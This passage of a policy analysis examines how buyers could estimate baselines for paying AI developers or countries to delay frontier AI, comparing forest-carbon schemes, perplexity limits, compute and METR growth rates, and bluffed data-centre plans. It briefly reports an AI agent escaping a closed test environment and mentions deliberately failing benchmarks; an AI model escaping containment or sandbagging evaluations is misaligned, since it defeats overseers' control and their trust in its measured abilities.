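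Calculating the baseline afterwards therefore looks better for a province or a handful of early sellers, provided the certifier first tests its method on placebos. The formula is more practical if a fund hopes to enrol most forest countries, because it doesn't need any of them to stay outside as a comparison.

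## How could the course of frontier AI development without a deal be estimated?

Suppose several governments offer $10 billion to a company, or to a state with its own AI programme, to hold off training its next AI system for two years. They would need a reference level for what the seller would have built anyway, and the obvious source is again the seller. Nobody has signed such a deal. But in late 2026 the leading developers began to argue in public about how to measure AI progress so that they could agree to limit it, and a measure that works for a limit might also work for a reference level.

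Developers may show some restraint even without a deal. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks that November. Nobody paid for either delay. A buyer that had signed a contract in August with a baseline that assumed uninterrupted training would have paid for both, much as a donor would overpay Brazil for policies that predated the Amazon Fund.

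### What a buyer could measure

AI has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whichever tree it comes from. The harm from an AI system depends on what it can do, but outsiders can most easily count the chips, power and money that go into it.

| Measure | Can outsiders check it? | How a seller could distort it | How well it tracks dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
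| Installed chips | Partly, from sales records and inspections | Buy chips early, or hide some abroad | Loosely, since chips also serve customers |
| Power capacity | Largely, from satellite images and grid connections | Reserve power it doesn't need | Loosely, and with a delay |
| Training compute | Only with access to company records | Relabel part of a training run as research | Poorly when methods are improving fast |
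| Spending | Yearly totals, from audited accounts | Move costs between AI and other business | Loosely |
| Benchmark scores | Yes, for released models | Train for the test, or fail it on purpose | Well, until scores approach the maximum |
| Perplexity | Only with access to the raw model | Change the training data or how the model divides up text | Misses everything learned after the first stage of training |

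Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. This matters less for a baseline, because chips and power still limit what a company could have trained. But a company that expects an offer has a reason to raise that limit by buying more chips first, since it can sell or use them afterwards.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, looks closer to what a buyer wants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses it to work out how much of AI's improvement comes from bigger training runs and how much from better software. In 2024 the group estimated that compute for frontier models was growing four to five times a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and three years of fourfold growth would bring that to 1.3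 × 10²⁷. But Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, because better methods had outpaced the growth in compute. For those models, the projection would have been more than twelve times the actual figure. A buyer using it would have paid Anthropic to forgo compute it never meant to use, while its models kept improving.

Counting the compute in finished models also leaves out the compute used for research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who says companies put a lot of their compute into experiments to find the best training recipes. A company could honour a ban on large training runs and spend the two years on experiments instead.

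Test scores are closer to the harm, but a test stops measuring progress well once models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that most developers once reported, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to Understanding AI. Extending a straight line through those results would have given about 115% for 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, and errors in the questions make it almost impossible to score much above 93% honestly. Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index with no fixed maximum. It found that the best score on that index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a buyer who had extended the old trend would have expected only about half the progress that followed.

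Asking the company's own staff is unlikely to help much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models. Although nobody was paying those staff to exaggerate, METR (2026) concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

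### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. To test the result, they give it text it hasn't seen and note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the published figure is

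log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

so lower is better. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not go beyond it until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea a week later, but Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

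Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it is easy to game and does not account for reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks such as writing working code. The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply as Faisal reports them, with scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

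| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a limit would leave untouched by fitting the scores of 19 models whose parameters anyone can download to their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the overall trend, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this carries over to the leading companies' models, a buyer that paid for a complete freeze in perplexity would stop only about half of the progress. It might well stop less, because a company that couldn't improve its pretraining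 would put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 90, dividing it into 100 tokens gives 0.90 per token, about GPT-4's level, while dividing it into 120 gives 0.75, which looks better than the result for the model that made the breakthroughs in mathematics. Measuring loss per character removes this problem.

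Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. They think auditors would easily notice this trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was an attempt to game the limit or research. They still favour a limit, since people could amend the standard as they found abuses.

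Under a plain limit, a company only has an incentive to make its current model look weak. A paid deal with a baseline would also give it an incentive to look as though it had been about to make a big advance, so it would gain from publishing impressive figures before the deal and poor ones afterwards.

### Averages and lines under exponential growth

Suppose a company's AI activity, in whatever unit the parties choose, has quadrupled every year, from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and then 256. The methods that countries use for forests give the following baselines for next year.

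| Method | Baseline for next year |
|---|---|
| Five-year average | 68 |
| Straight line through the five years | 239 |
| Fourfold growth | 1,024 |

A baseline set at the average of past activity may be wrong by half for a forest, but for the AI company it is wrong by a factor of 15. If the company stopped growing, it would give up three-quarters of next year's expected activity and still be at nearly four times its baseline. Even a straight-line projection of past growth falls below what the company is already doing. The buyer therefore has to project a growth rate and worry about who chose it.

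If the company claims that its activity would have grown fivefold a year, its projection for the third year rises from 16,384 to 32,000. In general, overstating the yearly growth factor *g* as *g*′ multiplies the projection for year *n* by

(*g*′ / *g*)ⁿ

If a projection uses an annual growth factor of 5 when the correct factor is 4, it is 25% too high after one year, 95% after three and 205% after five. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for training compute was a factor of 4 to 5 per year, so a company could claim a factor of 5 and stay within the published range.

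The company can also raise the growth rate by changing its records. A country benefits from overstating its past deforestation, whereas a company whose baseline follows a growth curve benefits from understating its early years and overstating its latest one. Suppose an analyst estimates the growth rate in the usual way, by fitting a line to the logarithms of the five figures. If the company reports its first year as 0.5 instead of 1, the third-year projection rises by 74%, to about 28,500, although the change is only half a unit in a total of 341. An auditor would probably find the oldest records hardest to check.

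The parties could make the baseline much less sensitive to the growth rate by measuring delay instead of quantity. If activity is *E*₀ when the deal starts and *E* after *n* years,

delay = *n* − ln(*E* / *E*₀) / ln *g*

Suppose the company starts at 256 units of activity and agrees to let its activity double each year instead of quadrupling. After three years it is at 2,048 units, which it would have reached in a year and a half without the deal, so the deal has delayed it by a year and a half. At the true growth rate, it has forgone 14,336 units in the third year. If it claims it would have grown fivefold each year, that figure more than doubles to 29,952, but the measured delay rises only from 1.5 years to 1.7. If the company had frozen its activity completely, the delay would be three years whatever growth it claimed. Measuring the delay doesn't protect a buyer from a company that was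 going to slow down anyway, because the true growth rate would then be much lower than either fourfold or fivefold.

### How uncertain the growth rate is

METR measures progress by the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to finish each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The table shows the growth a buyer would project from METR's estimates of how quickly that length doubles.

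| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years from 2019, January 2026 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| From 2023, original tasks | 165.3 days | 4.6-fold | 99-fold |
| From 2023, revised tasks, January 2026 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 331-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1,024-fold |

According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours by November 2026. After three years, that becomes about seven months of full-time work at the slowest rate in the table and nearly fourteen years at the fastest. The choice of reference period accounts for part of the gap, as it does with forests. But the January figures from METR (2026) imply that changing the set of tasks alone more than tripled the three-year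 projection for models from 2023 onwards, even though nobody had a financial stake in the result.

Task length also measures some abilities better than others. In the November update, the models did less well at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a deal is meant to prevent a system that can run AI research by itself, the buyer needs to know how good models are at judgement as well as coding.

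A trend can also stop, and a flat measure can start to improve. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At that rate, the amount would have grown almost another 300-fold by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but it grew only tenfold. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They then improved sharply in 2026. A perplexity baseline drawn in December 2025 could reasonably have been flat, and it would have badly underestimated the next year's improvement.

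The growth rate may now be rising because AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier pace was 10 points a year on some index, a three-year baseline could be anywhere from 39 to 90 points, even if the speed-up goes no further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks further acceleration has become more likely but could still be held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Forests do not supply the labour that clears them, whereas AI can contribute to AI research, so the forest record is little help in estimating this effect.

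### What companies announce and what they build

A buyer might try using the seller's published plans instead of these projections. In early 2025 Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected about $75 billion. Meta spent $72 billion, 16% more than the middle of its range, and Alphabet spent $91 billion, 22% more than it had expected. Most of this spending was on data centres and their equipment, though not all of it was for AI.

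MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers in China had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 new centres were running by the end of 2024. Many of the other projects had had little time to finish. Chinese media also reported that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle, so even a count of finished centres would have greatly overstated how much AI development was under way.

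These are only a few cases, but the difference makes sense. A listed company embarrasses itself if it promises investors more than it delivers, and it forecasts only one year ahead. A local government can please its superiors just by announcing a plan, and its plans deserve about as much trust as the Republic of the Congo's plans for plantations. If payments depended on announced plans, listed companies would also have a reason to announce more. Their forecasts to investors from before anyone proposed a deal are therefore better evidence than later ones.

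Delays also distort a baseline more when growth is fast. The commentator Nesov expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra system, announced for 2027, to reach only a fraction of its eventual numbers in 2028 and most of them in 2029. If a company's activity would have quadrupled every year but its chips arrive two years late, a baseline set from the announced date could be 16 times too high. For a forest where clearing rises by 4,000 hectares a year, the same delay would make the baseline 8,000 hectares too high.

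### Where the comparison with forests fails

Satellites photograph every forest, but AI companies keep most of what a buyer would need to see confidential. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and a paid deal could give auditors access similar to METR's. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. So even a company that honestly disclosed everything may not know what it would have built without a deal.

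Anthropic has offered to publish more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to monitor the figures. A record from before a deal would be valuable because Anthropic expects the numbers to change once companies coordinate on slowing down.

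There are also very few sellers. Researchers could test deforestation forecasts on thousands of jurisdictions and discard the methods that failed, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and they differ a lot. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue is growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Over three years, 3.5-fold annual growth would multiply revenue by 43, and tenfold growth would multiply it by 1,000. An industry average would fit neither company, and a buyer has too few sellers to rely on overestimates and underestimates cancelling out.

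Other developers are also hard to use as a comparison group. The closest match is the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best scores of the open-weight models Ivanov studied rose by 13.3 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 for the whole frontier. But one developer's pause can change the progress of the others. If a leader stops and its followers have less to copy, they will slow down too, and a baseline based on their progress will be too low. If they instead take on its customers and staff, they may speed up, and the baseline will be too high. Ranchers who move to the next province can only make a forest baseline too high, because they add to deforestation there.

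Limiting one kind of activity can also make the period after the limit worse. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Others could steal these methods, or the companies could use them all at once when the limit ended and return close to their old course. Protecting a forest for five years doesn't similarly enable a country to clear it much faster afterwards. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would usually be worthwhile, but they would prefer to limit research on training methods as well.

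The most important difference between deforestation and AI development is how the harm occurs. If a country halves its clearing, it prevents about half the damage, and a donor can add up the tonnes of avoided emissions from many countries. The danger from AI may come from one developer building one system that people can't control. If activity quadruples every year, halving it delays when it crosses any given threshold by only six months. Five companies that stop short of the threshold may achieve very little if a sixth, which refused the money, crosses it on schedule. A buyer would therefore need to estimate when each developer would have crossed the threshold, including those it isn't paying, and the existing measures were not designed for that.

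## How could forgone AI development be paid for without rewarding exaggerated plans?

Published proposals for rewarding AI restraint mostly set a ceiling and reward countries that stay under it, rather than estimating what each country would otherwise have built.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to declare their chips. The treaty would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and use sanctions to put pressure on countries that don't join. The draft mentions compensation only for American owners whose chips the government takes over, so the payments would be for existing property rather than plans.

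Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a more detailed offer. A US-led coalition would build the most advanced AI jointly. Other countries that verifiably stayed under 10²⁷ operations could buy access to its models, trade in AI products and share 10% of the project's equity, half of it split equally among them and half by population. If some 190 countries qualified, one with 60 million people would own about 0.06% of the project, regardless of what it had planned to build. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a similar bargain, in which other countries follow rules set by the United States and China in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

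In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) make the argument closest to paying for a reduction from a reference level. They suggest that a state that trusts the AI leaders to share their gains may do better by "reducing its own AI investments" than by racing. They add that monitoring may be needed to verify safe practices, but they don't give a reference level for measuring the reduction.

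None of these proposals is built around a baseline, so the rest of this section applies the forest evidence to an invented country. Nobody has tested any of the rules on AI.

Exaggeration could be a problem even so. Forethought lists ways other countries could press the United States to share control of the project. They could threaten to start their own AI programme, or buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in a joint project. It adds that such threats "might not even need to be particularly credible" if the countries were asking for little.

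### A cluster announced before the talks

Suppose a country of 60 million people has 20,000 advanced AI chips and no serious plan to buy more. A few weeks before treaty talks open, its president announces plans for a cluster of another 100,000 chips. The country has no money, power supply or customers for the cluster, but the other governments don't know that. They offer $10,000 a year for five years for each chip a country forgoes.

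If the payers accept the announcement as the baseline, the country receives $1 billion a year for changing nothing. A country that really meant to build the cluster would make the same announcement. Suppose this second country would lose $5,000 in profit per chip each year, or $500 million a year in total, by giving up the cluster. The table shows what each country would do under different rules.

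| Rule | Bluffer receives (a year) | Gain from bluffing (a year) | Does the genuine builder accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced plans count | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Only plans from before a cut-off date count | $0 | $0 | Only if its plan is old enough |
| Only installed or paid-for chips count | $0 | $0 | Only if it has already paid |
| Menu that includes "stop at 70,000 chips for $250 million" | $250 million | $250 million | Yes, but it adds 50,000 chips |
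| Announced plans count, with a deposit | $1 billion, unless caught | Depends on the chance of being caught | Only if it can afford the deposit |
| Baseline of 500 chips per million people | $100 million | $0 | No |
| $500 million for anyone with 20,000 chips or fewer | $500 million | $0 | Just |

### Cut-off dates and proof of building

A cut-off date makes the president's speech worthless if it falls before anyone expected a deal. If governments announce the date in advance, countries will rush to build, just as landholders clear forest before a new rule takes effect. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days after it takes effect to register their chips.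 This is harmless because the treaty doesn't pay countries per chip, but if payments depended on the register, the fastest builders would have just enough time to inflate it.

The rush could be profitable even for a country with no use for the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost $3.1 billion. If the country bought them before the count and resold them at half price afterwards, it would lose $1.6 billion and collect $5 billion over five years. Somebody else would then be using the chips. In general, buying chips just to have them counted pays if

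yearly payment per chip × years > loss on resale per chip

With these figures, any payment above about $3,100 a year rewards the rush, while the genuine builder won't accept less than $5,000. Any payment the genuine builder would accept therefore also rewards the rush, so the scheme has to rely on the date rather than the price to exclude it.

An early cut-off date underpays developers that are growing quickly. If a developer's activity quadruples every year, a cut-off two years back covers only a sixteenth of its current activity. A genuine builder that started last year would be paid nothing to give up its cluster, so it would build the cluster anyway.

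Governments could prepare better records before anyone discusses payment. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal AI systems have become. The purpose is to build trust and warn of danger, but the exchange would also leave a dated record that neither side had written to increase a payment.

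A deal can create an unintended cut-off date. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains that under Plan A, data centres built after the agreement would be destroyed if it collapsed, so that neither side could race faster than before. Chips bought before the agreement would survive a collapse, which gives both sides a reason to stock up before they sign.

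The buyers could ask for proof that a project is real instead of using a date. Announcements alone are poor evidence. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reports that companies announced more than 70 AI data centres of over a gigawatt in a year, and cites a study indicating that half of all planned data centres will be delayed or never built. In February 2026, up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

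A government can easily produce some kinds of proof, because it issues its own permits and a state bank can sign a loan that nobody draws. A non-refundable payment to a chip supplier is much harder to fake. Installed chips are the most convincing evidence, but they are also what a country would rush to buy, so this rule works best with a cut-off date. Even then, the rule penalises a country that decides slowly and honestly, because such a country has no convincing proof until it has spent most of the money.

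### Menus and deposits

When buyers offer a menu of contracts, the bluffer can sign the one meant for the genuine builder at no cost, like the low emitter in the forest example. If the buyers offer $500 million to stay at 20,000 chips, both countries accept. Offering $250 million to stop at 70,000 instead would halve the bluffer's profit, but the genuine builder would then install 50,000 more chips than under the first offer.

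Asking less of the country under the most pressure makes sense for forests, but with AI the country under the most pressure is also the most likely to build a dangerous system.

Fear also makes bluffing more profitable. Let *q* be the probability that the plan is genuine, and *V* what stopping the cluster is worth to the buyers each year. Paying $500 million is worthwhile if

*q* × *V* > $500 million

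If *V* is $1 billion, the buyers should pay only if the plan is more likely than not to be genuine. If they think the cluster could do $10 billion of expected harm a year, they should pay even when they are 94% sure the president is bluffing. A country that knows this has little need to make its plans convincing.

A deposit would give the bluffer something to lose. The country would hand over a sum *D* when it claimed a baseline above its record, and forfeit it, along with the payments, if the plan proved empty. If the bluff is worth *G* in total and the chance of exposure is *π*, the deposit deters it when

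*D* > *G* × (1 − *π*) / *π*

To deter a bluff worth $5 billion over five years, a deposit must exceed $5 billion if the chance of exposure is 50%, or $1.25 billion if it is 80%.

The bluff is hard to expose, however, because a country that has agreed not to build can't show that it would have. Auditors could look for power contracts and chip orders, but that would bring back the previous rule. Buyers could instead reject a few claims at random and watch whether those countries build. This would test the claims, but it would let some genuine builders finish their clusters. A bluffing country might also build a cluster, since it would rather spend $3.1 billion on chips than lose $5 billion.

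Deposits are also hard on honest countries. If half of all planned data centres are late or never finished, a country could fully intend to build what it planned and still lose its deposit because a grid connection was delayed. A poor country might not be able to raise the deposit.

### Formulas and ceilings

Under a common formula, the announcement doesn't raise the bluffer's payment, because the baseline doesn't depend on what a country says. At 500 chips per million people, the bluffer's baseline is 30,000 chips, and it receives $100 million a year for being 10,000 below that. A country of the same size with no chips receives $300 million. The genuine builder is offered the same $100 million as the bluffer, but refuses it and builds.

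Basing the formula on existing capacity would send less money to countries with no AI industry. Suppose the buyers assume each country would have doubled its chips. The bluffer then receives $200 million for not expanding, and every chip it adds before the count brings in another $10,000 a year and still serves customers. A late starter with no chips gets nothing, even if its plans are serious.

Formulas of this kind can also underestimate countries that act together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their existing and planned computing power. Buyers who counted only each country's own chips would miss this joint capacity. Plan A's proposal to let countries trade permits for computing power would run into the same difficulty, because someone would first have to decide whether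 to allocate the permits by population, installed chips or some other measure.

A fixed ceiling with a flat reward removes the need to estimate a counterfactual. Our country receives its $500 million whether or not the president makes the speech. It may still gain from bluffing during the talks if enough countries claim to have large plans and this pushes up the reward, but every other country would share that gain.

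The restraint that the reward achieves depends on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the bluffer's 20,000 chips would need about 80 weeks to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷, and the genuine builder's 120,000 would need about 13. The genuine builder would be giving up something it could easily do, but the bluffer would mostly be rewarded for not doing something it was never likely to try. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴, which the bluffer could reach in about 13 hours. Both countries would then be giving something up, but they would also lose more of AI's benefits.

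A fixed ceiling also restrains countries less every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take a twenty-seventh as many in three years, and the bluffer's existing chips could train it in three weeks without breaking the limit. (Their treaty would ban much of the research behind this trend.) The coalition would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and countries could demand more money each time. A critique of Plan A titled *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to allow, other than leaders bargaining and making threats.

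### Paying for a difference or for a verified state

These rules pay either for the difference from a baseline or for a state of affairs that inspectors can verify. Paying for the difference directs money to countries that are giving something up. Suppose 50 countries join the talks and only two would really build a cluster. A flat reward of $500 million each costs $25 billion a year, or $12.5 billion for each cluster it prevents. If buyers paid $5,000 for each chip forgone, they would pay the two real builders $1 billion in total. Each country that falsely announced the same plans would add $500 million, so the total would reach $25 billion only if all 48 others did so.

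But if one president's bluff about 100,000 chips succeeds, the next can announce 300,000. A country that inflates its forest baseline by choosing convenient years wastes the donor's money but doesn't cut down any more trees. If a country installs chips to inflate its AI baseline, money meant to slow AI development ends up paying for more of it. A flat reward gives countries no reason to install extra chips, so the case for paying for a verified state is stronger for AI than for forests.

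The waste would also be smaller if the reward were cheap to provide. Access to models, the right to trade and a promise to respect a country's sovereignty cost the coalition much less than $500 million in cash. They may not persuade a genuine builder, but most countries aren't genuine builders. *Introducing Plan A* says that rewards for other countries aren't "strictly necessary", because only the United States and China can do much with AI. That may change. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the falling cost of copying an AI capability steadily increases the number of actors that want to acquire it.

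Some rewards could make matters worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing particular AI technologies could narrow the gap between leading and lagging states and draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Selling access to a model that runs on the coalition's own computers seems safer than handing over chips.

A sensible compromise might give these cheap benefits to every country that stays under the ceiling, and reserve cash for the few that had paid for large clusters before the cut-off date. Countries would then gain very little by exaggerating their plans. The compromise would still deny cash to a country that really intended to build but started late. The buyers would have to decide whether to negotiate with that country separately, and doing so would show others that they could be paid for late plans too.

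The countries with the most to give up are also the hardest to pay. The leader in AI, which would give up more than any other country, wouldn't be interested in a 0.06% share of a joint project. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the lagging side could offer concessions to bring the leader into a treaty. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees the opposite difficulty between the United States and China, because the terms that would attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject.

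Penalties are an alternative to payment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race between nations, concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave each side's payoffs unchanged. Penalties can change those payoffs, just as rewards can. A proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong would cut off AI hardware and software to countries outside an agreement, with sanctions that could grow into full economic isolation. Under such a rule, a president would have no reason to announce a cluster that didn't exist, but would want to hide a real one.
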